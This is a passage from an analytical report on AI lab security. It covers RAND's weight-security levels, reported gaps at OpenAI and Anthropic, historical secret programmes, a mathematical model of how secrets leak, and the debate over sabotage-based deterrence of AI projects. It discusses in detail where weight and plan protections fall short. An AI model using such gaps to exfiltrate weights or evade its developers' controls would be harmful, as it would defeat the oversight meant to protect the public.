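| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | More than one person's approval for sensitive access, a programme to detect insiders |
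| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection of executives |

A state that believed a foreign lab was close to a decisive advantage would probably make spying on it a top priority, so a lab planning to gain such an advantage would need level 5 security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach that level yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration* in the newsletter multipliercg.

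RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders have few cases to check these opinions against.

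RAND focused on model weights, which suit this kind of protection. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice, and most employees can use a model without being able to read its weights. RAND left out the model's architecture (its basic design), partly because an engineer could memorize it. A lab's plan would be even easier to memorize.

### The labs' current ratings

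On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the report cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. It is unclear how the assessors reached the rating.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the two companies were "not even fully" at level 3 of RAND's scale, well below what a lab would need against a state like China, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen thought stronger protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, giving fewer employees access, and getting government help, including classified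 threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted on the scale, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 can matter because level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A lab just short of level 3 might lack the measures meant to stop a dishonest employee.

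Other evidence broadly supports the rating. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker said none of this was public, so the estimate is only one specialist's impression.

The companies' own documents are better evidence, because they contain admissions that a company would rather not make. In 2025 Anthropic described the security half of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as protecting model weights against "non-state threat actors". ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own policy and is different from RAND's SL3. The security measures included limits on how much data could leave the company's systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions.

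Anthropic was more explicit in its August 2026 risk report, which the security blog rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's security standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. An earlier version of the policy also excluded insiders working for a state, so the standard has never covered an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard. The admission is credible, although Anthropic has a reason to present the shortfall as industry-wide.

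Anthropic expects security to get harder because it is spreading its work over more data centres, run by providers whose security varies, and because it thinks attackers will gain from better AI faster than defenders will. It also expects weight theft to become more tempting as it closes off easier ways of exploiting its models, such as distillation. It lists ten controls on its weights but has blacked out the caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

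Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims for itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, opens with recommendations for all developers. When the policy's third version came out, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these recommendations included RAND's security level 4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

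*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, doubts that Anthropic meets even its narrower promise. It argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business. The post does not accuse either company of doing this. A cloud provider's staff, such as the engineers who run Google's data centres, might also be able to tell when a large training run had begun.

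A smaller breach came to light in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But access to a restricted model could still help a rival judge the timing of a plan that depended on the model's abilities.

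### What employees told Gladstone AI

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, interviewed people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in coordination with the State Department. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) about poor security and cavalier attitudes, such as employees taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. RAND's level 2 includes strict rules on remote work, so a lab that allowed this with sensitive material would have had trouble claiming even that level.

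Edouard Harris also relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a security official at one lab. The official was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. As the Harrises noted, this assumes that a thief would reveal what it stole. That assumption would be even less safe for a stolen plan, which a rival government could use for years without releasing anything.

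The testimony has serious weaknesses. To protect its sources, Gladstone did not name them or say which lab did what. The story about the security official reached the newspaper third-hand, and the official might have put the point less crudely. Edouard Harris also claimed that others were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis", but a few anecdotes about lax habits cannot establish that. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. The interviews are reasonable evidence that some labs were careless in 2024, but most of the tightening in security came later.

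### Compartments and what they cost

OpenAI started strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025. People close to the company, cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, said it tightened control of sensitive information and vetted staff more closely. It also introduced biometric checks in its offices and isolated some of its most sensitive material. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, after much of this work had begun, and allegedly recorded executives' meetings for weeks. If the allegations are true, the new measures either did not cover conference-room conversations or failed to protect them.

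Limiting who may know about a project creates a compartment, security officials' term for a group whose members may discuss a subject only with one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main defence in their five-level scale for protecting algorithmic secrets, which builds on RAND's scale for weights. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic secrets. The first two levels for algorithmic secrets are mostly basic security practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, separate networks and a programme to detect insider threats.

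At the top two levels, a lab would start to resemble a secret government laboratory. Researchers would work in shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and on whom they talked to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because the secret exists wherever people talk and write, so the restrictions have to apply there too.

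Any slowdown from tighter security matters a great deal to a company that plans to use its lead. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and tighter security slows its research by a fifth. If the rival keeps its pace, the lead will be gone in 20 months. Nobody has measured how much level 4 or 5 would slow a lab, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. But leaders in a close race would feel pressure to put off the protection their plan needs. multipliercg reports that the labs' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development, which rules out some of the strongest measures.

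Isolation would also be awkward because the labs use their own models so much. In February 2026 Anthropic said it used Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, heavily within the company for coding and other tasks. RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of keeping a service running, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

Security measures can also make labs less open. In 2023 Google DeepMind told American lawmakers that it was rethinking how it published research because of how China might use it, The Washington Times reported. Inside a lab, people who know only their own part of a project are less likely to spot a mistake in someone else's and less able to object to the project's purpose.

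A lab should find it much easier to restrict knowledge of a strategic plan than of its research, because engineers can train a model without knowing what the board intends to do with it. This would become harder when the plan needed technical preparation and more people had to know about it.

### A plan is not a weight file

Protecting a lab's weights is separate from keeping its plans secret. Most of the leading Chinese models that multipliercg knows of have open weights, so they would score nothing for weight security, but that does not expose their makers' plans. Conversely, an American lab might protect its weights from every intelligence service while an executive told a friend about its plans over dinner.

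Size explains much of the difference. If a lab limited the data leaving its weight store to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to take a two-terabyte model, which would give the security team time to notice. At the same rate, a two-page memo of the board's plan would take a few thousandths of a second, and most people could remember the gist without copying it.

The main advantage a plan has over model weights is that fewer people need to know it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab could not secure its weights unless it limited access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A board could keep a plan within that number without any new technology.

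A company can require two employees to approve each access to its model weights, so that even the chief executive could not copy them alone, but it can't require a second person's approval before the chief executive says something. The recommendation that labs protect themselves against their own chief executives therefore makes sense for files but does little to protect plans. The people a company would most need to guard against are the ones who made the plans, so it can't deny them access.

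Plans also spread through ordinary business. Suppliers see a company's contracts for chips and electricity. If the company needs new skills, such as experience in offensive cyber operations, it has to advertise or approach people, and some of them will turn the job down and talk about it. Officials whose consent it seeks will brief their colleagues. A patient analyst could piece the plan together from what these people know, even if none of them has seen it. Weights don't leave a trail like this, since a company can store a finished model without telling anyone new.

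### Which stronger measures would protect a plan

Most of the measures RAND adds at levels 4 and 5 concern the machines that hold the weights. Some of the measures for people or premises would also protect a company's plans, though often only if the company applied them more widely than RAND asks.

| Measure | Level | Effect on the secrecy of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 | None, because a plan is too small |
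| Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it | 4 | None for anything people say or read |
| Isolated storage, and at level 5 a fully separate network | 4–5 | Little, unless leaders keep every written trace of the plan there |
| Ban on unauthorised devices | 4 | Useful against recorders and phones in meeting rooms |
| Integrity tests and a stronger insider programme | 4 | Some, if they include executives and their assistants |
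| Vetting of investors and others with influence | 4 | Strong, because these people may hear plans legitimately |
| Putting leak prevention ahead of other goals | 4 | Strong, if leaders follow it themselves |
| Protection of executives | 5 | Some against threats and theft, little against a trusted companion |
| Protection equal to that for Top Secret material | 5 | Strong, if it covers conversations about the plan |

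At the earlier level 3, RAND calls for routine and meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices, which would include hidden recorders, but it lists the sweeps under the physical security of the weights. A company could meet the requirement by sweeping its data centres every week without ever checking an executive conference room. Extending the sweeps to a few meeting rooms would cost very little compared with rebuilding a data centre, and would probably protect a plan better than any of the hardware at level 4.

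Vetting investors can make it harder to raise money. Investors can often expect to hear about a company's direction before they invest, and a company raising tens of billions of dollars may need funds from foreign governments or people close to them. The company can turn that money down, tell those investors less than it tells others, or accept that they will know some of its plans.

A company could also reveal that it has a secret plan by protecting it too visibly. Employees notice when a floor closes, when colleagues stop talking about their work or when executives start leaving their phones outside a room. A source among them could report that something secret had begun without knowing what it was. Labs that already restrict many projects would reveal less by adding another, so a company that expects to need a secret room would do better to build several and use them for routine business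 first.

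## Estimating how long a plan stays secret: case counts, past programmes and a simple model

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a lab could withstand, but they don't show how long a secret would last. Estimating that requires the rate at which secrets get out, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Rough substitutes come from lists of known spying cases, old secret programmes whose history is now public, and a mathematical model of how groups keep secrets.

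### What a list of known cases can give

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) keeps a list of Chinese spying cases from public sources. *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) had 152 entries, and a later edition has 224. Of the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 49 per cent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens and 10 per cent involved people of other nationalities. Just over half of these cases were attempts to get commercial technology, and 17 per cent concerned information about civilian agencies or politicians.

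The total depends heavily on what CSIS chose to count. CSIS left out spying on other countries and on American firms in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. Adding the lawsuits would make the list more than six times as long. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) reports 274 documented cases, but that figure covers the whole world.

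The entries also differ in size and certainty. One covers a technical director who downloaded a paint company's secrets, and another covers a series of attacks on 72 organisations. The same probing of 23 gas pipeline companies appears under both June 2012 and February 2013. CSIS lists an attempt by the Pangang Group to steal secrets from the chemical company DuPont, although the Justice Department later dropped its case against the group.

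A few entries do concern plans. According to CSIS, Chinese hackers took information about future policy from both main presidential campaigns in 2008. In 2009 they took information about Coca-Cola's attempt to buy a Chinese juice company for $2.4 billion. These thefts suggest that Chinese hackers will go after an organisation's plans when those plans affect China, but two cases don't show how often the hackers try or fail.

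The CSIS list can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it mixes successful thefts with failed attempts and omits every operation that nobody noticed or reported. Its 224 entries imply about 250 operations if investigators expose nine in ten, and 2,240 if they expose one in ten. CSIS warns that the list is probably incomplete and that the rise in cases after 2009 may partly reflect Washington's greater willingness to blame China publicly.

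The dates of reported cases are a poor guide to when the spying happened. Prosecutors charged Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, in 2008, but concluded that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. CSIS also notes that reported cases dipped sharply after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial spying by government bodies. Hackers may have stopped for a while or taken more care to hide.

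CSIS concludes that nationality predicts espionage and ethnicity does not. Its list can't support the claim about nationality, because a list restricted to Chinese espionage will contain mostly Chinese nationals whatever the truth about recruitment. Testing that claim would require the number of Chinese nationals in similar jobs who never spied, which nobody has included.

### The Manhattan Project

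Studying old secret programmes avoids some of these problems, because archives, decoded messages and defectors have revealed both what the owners tried to hide and what foreign governments learned. The best documented is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War.

Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at about 125,000 but argues that the cumulative total better measures how many people it took to build the bomb. Some estimates put that total above 600,000, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. The cumulative total also matters for secrecy, since people who leave a job still remember it. But the vast majority of workers did not know what the project was for, so far fewer could have given it away.

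The Manhattan Project's security officers wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), a US Department of Energy history, concludes that they succeeded against Germany and Japan. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that a bomb project existed, but no German or Japanese spy got inside it.

In September 1941, almost a year before the US Army created the organisation that ran the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb. The source was probably John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary, though he denied it in 1993. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who also spied for Moscow, sent a similar report at about the same time.

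Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, reached the same suspicion without any secret source. He noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing much about fission, took this as a sign that the research was being kept secret, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

Spies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory passed the details to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941, moved to the laboratory in 1944 and passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, made contact with Soviet intelligence that November. His information was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm it. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed what he learned to the Soviets through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) adds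 a fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whom declassified documents revealed only in 2019.

Historians still can't identify some of the other sources. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who it was. OSTI estimates that espionage brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the first American one.

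*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. In 1943 they looked into several clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and found that the sermons drew on a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Counterintelligence agents also found real Soviet contacts with physicists at Berkeley and Chicago, and removed the people concerned from secret work.

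These successes gave officials false confidence. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the project's 1944 internal history, which credits prompt action with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". Fuchs was already at Los Alamos that year, and none of the main spies was under suspicion. Hall's spying became public more than 50 years later (Los Alamos Daily Post, *A Secrecy Sieve*). A lab's security team could likewise catch many careless employees and wrongly conclude that its leaders' plans were safe.

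### Ultra and Biopreparat

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages, mostly German, that codebreakers at Bletchley Park had deciphered. About 9,000 people worked there or at its outstations by early 1945. Germany never worked out that Britain was reading its Enigma cipher, although its navy investigated more than once why the Allies kept finding its submarines. The British disguised their source. For example, before attacking a convoy they had learned about from a decoded message, they might send an aircraft to "discover" it. The general public learned of Ultra in 1974, almost 30 years after the war.

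Moscow knew much earlier. Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and gave Soviet intelligence deciphered German messages, including some about preparations for the battle of Kursk. The British government had chosen to tell Stalin some of what it learned without revealing how. Britain kept the secret from Germany throughout the war but lost it to its Soviet ally, which had sympathisers inside British institutions and put far more effort than Germany into recruiting them.

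Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons from the early 1970s, in breach of a treaty that Moscow had signed in 1972. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated its staff at about 30,000. American officials suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme, particularly after a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military plant in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the Americans could not prove otherwise. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992.

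Biopreparat kept its secret for about 16 years even though it was larger than today's AI labs. The Soviet state could restrict where its scientists travelled and whom they met, and many employees could believe they were working on vaccines or defences. A project with a harmless explanation needs fewer people to keep its secret. An AI lab would have such an explanation too, since nearly all the work behind a decisive use of AI would look like ordinary model development.

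| Programme | People | What its owners kept secret | What leaked, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | About 125,000 at peak, few of whom knew the purpose | The bomb, from Germany and Japan | Its existence, to Moscow from 1941; its design, to Moscow from 1944 |
| Ultra, 1940–45 | About 9,000 by early 1945 | The broken ciphers, from Germany throughout the war and from the public until 1974 | Deciphered messages, to Moscow in 1942–43 |
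| Biopreparat, from the early 1970s | About 30,000, by Alibek's account | The weapons work, for about 16 years | A director's inside account, to Britain in 1989 |

These three programmes are famous partly because someone eventually exposed them, and a programme that stayed secret for ever couldn't appear in the table. They still show that headcount alone is a poor predictor of how long a secret lasts. Biopreparat had over three times Ultra's staff, yet about 16 years passed before Pasechnik described it to a foreign government. Cairncross was passing Ultra's messages to Moscow by 1942.

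### A model of how conspiracies fail

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the probability that a secret gets out from the number of people who know it and the time that has passed. He wanted to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that everyone involved tries to keep the secret, that each person has a small yearly chance *p* of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it.

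If *N* people know the secret and each independently has a probability *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treated this chance as a constant rate of exposure, φ. The probability of exposure within *t* years is then 1 − *e*^(−φ*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. The secret becomes less likely to survive as more people know it or as more time passes.

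He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the smallest leak rate consistent with that.

| Exposed secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Implied yearly leak rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an American programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
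| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results because he wanted to favour the conspirators. At that rate, up to about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure. The limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. If the FBI case is the better guide, the five-year limit is only about 40 people.

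Grimes published a correction five weeks later. His original formula was valid only while the number of people stayed the same, but he had also applied it to groups whose members die or leave. For those groups, his curves showed the risk of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the single rate with a running total of the risk over time. He had originally found that, for a single event whose participants gradually die, the risk of exposure passed 5 per cent at about 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people within ten years. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

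Another weakness is that Grimes's yearly rate can never exceed one exposure a year, however many people know the secret. By his formula, a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the corrected model by the week, which moves the limit to one exposure a week. He finds that a cover-up involving about 2.1 million telecoms employees would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 20 weeks. With the same leak rate, the yearly version would take about three years to reach 95 per cent. The choice of time unit should not affect how long a secret is expected to last, but for a few dozen people with a low leak rate the difference is negligible.

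### What the leak rate measures

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects to the data more than to the formula. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he points out that three exposed cases don't show how many secrets have never come out. Leaving out those secrets makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks his other cautious assumptions outweigh it.

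Hagen's complaint about headcounts has the opposite effect. Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency for PRISM, although many of them probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times higher. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. Hagen also relays the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets were employees of the institutions concerned who found out what was going on, not conspirators.

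That objection matters for a lab's plans because employees could come across a plan without being told of it. *N* should include anyone in a position to do so. Hagen accepts that this number may be impossible to measure for a large institution. A lab could estimate it for a small project by checking who can open the relevant folders, enter the relevant rooms or read the relevant calendars.

Grimes also points out that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret long enough to achieve their purpose, even if everyone finds out afterwards. A board that intended to use a short lead would need secrecy only until it acted, so his century-long limits are much stricter than the board would need.

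Grimes's model differs most from espionage in what it counts as failure, because his data record when the public found out. If a foreign intelligence service had learned of PRISM three years earlier and kept quiet, his figures would be the same. By his definition the Manhattan Project kept its secret until August 1945, when the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, even though Moscow had known since 1941 that such a project was likely. A spy has good reason to avoid the publicity that a whistleblower wants. Some people who would never speak to a newspaper might speak to a government they sympathised with, while some whistleblowers would refuse to help a foreign state. The rate of leaks to foreign governments could therefore be quite different from the rate of leaks to the public, which is what Grimes measured and which matters less here.

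### A worked example with invented rates

A simpler formula shows how headcount, time and other risks combine. Let *N* be the number of people who know a plan and *p* the yearly chance that any one of them passes it to a rival state, knowingly or not. Let *h* be the yearly rate of breaches that don't depend on headcount, such as a hidden recorder in the boardroom or a hacker reading a chief executive's email. If the plan must stay secret for *T* years, the expected number of breaches is (*pN* + *h*)*T*. When breaches are independent of one another, the probability that none happens is

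exp(−(*pN* + *h*)*T*).

Suppose that 50 people know a plan for two years, that each has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of leaking it, and that there is no other risk. The expected number of breaches is 0.001 × 50 × 2, or 0.1, and the chance that the plan stays secret is about 90 per cent. With 1,000 people, the expected number is 2 and the chance falls to 14 per cent. Grimes's capped formula would give 28 per cent. The rates are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for a real company.

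| People who know | *p* = 0.1%, *h* = 0 | *p* = 0.1%, *h* = 0.2 | *p* = 1%, *h* = 0 | *p* = 1%, *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| 50 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 9% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If *h* is 0.2, meaning one breach of this kind every five years on average, the chance that a plan known to 50 people stays secret falls from 90 to 61 per cent. Telling fewer people would then help little. Cutting the group from 50 to 10 raises the chance only to 66 per cent, and even a plan known to nobody would have a 67 per cent chance. Sweeping the rooms for bugs and keeping the plan off the network would help more. The risk from leaks equals the risk from breaches when *N* is *h* divided by *p*, which is 200 people at a leak rate of 0.1 per cent and 20 people at 1 per cent. Above that number, limiting who knows is more urgent.

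Raising *p* from 0.1 to 1 per cent greatly reduces the chance that a group of 50 or more keeps its plan secret. With no other risk, that chance falls from 90 to 37 per cent for 50 people, but only from 98 to 82 per cent for ten. A very small group can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about how trustworthy its members are.

Time matters as much as headcount. Fifty people with *h* at 0.2 would have a 92 per cent chance of keeping a plan secret for four months, but only a 37 per cent chance over four years. A company could therefore improve its odds by deciding late, though a hurried plan might be worse.

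Few plans involve the same number of people throughout. Suppose that ten people know for 18 months and then 300 know for the last six, when engineers and officials have to prepare. The running total from Grimes's correction can account for this change. At a leak rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year, the first stage contributes 0.015 expected breaches and the second 0.15, so about nine-tenths of the risk from people comes in the final six months. A leak that late gives a rival less time to respond, but it is more likely to include the date.

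### Choosing a realistic rate

The historical programmes give a very rough idea of *p*. Four known spies worked at Los Alamos during the war. If the laboratory averaged 3,000 staff (a round figure chosen for illustration) over two and a half years, that is about one spy per 1,900 person-years, or an annual rate of about 0.05 per cent. This is over 100 times Grimes's lowest rate and half the lower rate in the worked example. Unidentified spies would raise the estimate. But many physicists in the 1940s admired the Soviet Union, then an American ally, and a rival state today might find fewer volunteers.

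If Biopreparat had 30,000 staff for all 16 years and Pasechnik was the first to reveal it, its leak rate was about one in 480,000 per person per year, roughly 250 times lower than the Los Alamos figure. This rate is too low for a fair comparison, because most of the staff knew only part of the truth and the headcount was probably smaller in the early years. Still, the two rates give very different results for 1,000 people keeping a plan secret for two years. They would have a 99.6 per cent chance of success at the Biopreparat rate and about 34 per cent at the Los Alamos rate, before counting any risk from recorders or hackers.

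### When leaks are not independent

The formula assumes that people leak independently of one another. This was partly true at Los Alamos, where Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at the same time without knowing that the others were spies. But all three sympathised with communism, and a shared motive can make many people more likely to leak. A lab's plan to use AI against another country might do the same if it appalled much of the staff.

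Suppose a board can't tell whether its staff would accept such a plan, and thinks the odds are even. If they accept it, each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it a year, and if they object, the chance is 1 per cent. For 50 people over two years, with no other risk, the chance of secrecy is the average of 90 and 37 per cent, or about 64 per cent. Putting the average leak rate of 0.55 per cent into the formula would give 58 per cent. For 1,000 people, the chance is about 7 per cent, while the formula gives about 0.002 per cent. Large groups can therefore keep secrets more often than the simple model predicts, because in some of them nearly everyone is loyal.

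Dependence between breaches also affects how much a rival can trust what it hears. A government might not risk acting on a single report, and Hall's information was useful to Moscow partly because it confirmed Fuchs's. If a rival needs two breaches before it believes a plan, 50 people with a leak rate of 0.1 per cent and *h* at 0.2 have a 91 per cent chance of avoiding a second breach over two years, compared with a 61 per cent chance of avoiding any. But this assumes the breaches are independent. If the first source recruits the second, as Rosenberg recruited Greenglass through family ties, a second report becomes much more likely but confirms much less, since both sources may be repeating the same mistake.

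## Arguments over whether espionage makes rivals' AI plans visible

Strategists who argue about whether espionage makes rivals' AI plans visible mostly start from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think threats of sabotage could keep AI powers from making a bid for dominance. Such threats work only if each power can watch the others, and the paper relies on spying as one way to do that.

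### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM a state would not wait for an attack. It would disable a threatening AI project early, and the fear of losing a project this way would discourage states from starting one. The argument has five steps:

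1. AI systems that do AI research without people could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it could fit a decade of progress into a year.
2. A rival state would see this as a threat to its survival, whether the leading state kept control of the AI or lost it.
3. The rival would notice the attempt in time, by spying and by watching the data centres it required.
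4. The rival could then stop or delay the project, starting with covert sabotage and going as far as missile strikes.
5. The leading state, knowing all this, would hold back or negotiate.

This reasoning gives little weight to what a lab's leaders intend. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. The same project would therefore face the same sabotage whether the lab's board had harmless or aggressive plans. Keeping an aggressive plan secret would not protect a lab from a rival that judged it by its data centres and research. A source among the executives could still tell the rival when the lab planned to hand its research over to AI systems.

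In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the deterrence argument holds. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he notes that they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

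### What a rival could see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this visibility will last, because developers might learn to spread the work over many sites or conceal it. They add that even if a project stayed in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the project's AI had become.

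In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American analysts could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing ahead. Or they might miss a new model design that needed no unusual amount of hardware. Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1 model, whose developers credited much of their success to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them. Washington had been watching Chinese AI for years, and DeepSeek wasn't hiding a weapons programme, so the surprise suggests that a deliberately concealed project would be hard to spot.

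Spying on AI developers would help less than it might seem, because they can't reliably predict what their own models will be able to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers often extend a model's abilities after its main training in ways they did not foresee. A spy who stole a lab's forecast for its next model would have only the lab's guess. According to the Modern War Institute, people may also take some time to agree that a system counts as superintelligent.

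A state that feared sabotage would try to look less advanced than it was. Arnold expects it to spread false information, perhaps with AI's help. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM, threaten massive retaliation and hide how far it has progressed. A reader who defends MAIM concedes in a comment on their article that poor visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The reader thinks this matters little while labs are badly protected and frontier data centres are few, but expects it to become a problem.

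### Early enough, and sure enough

How long a rival would have to respond depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. MIRI thinks a rival that waited until a lab deployed automated researchers would be waiting until the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to disrupt it. Delaney largely agrees, reasoning that if progress were much faster, China might notice too late, and if it were much slower, China could probably keep up and would have no reason to attack.

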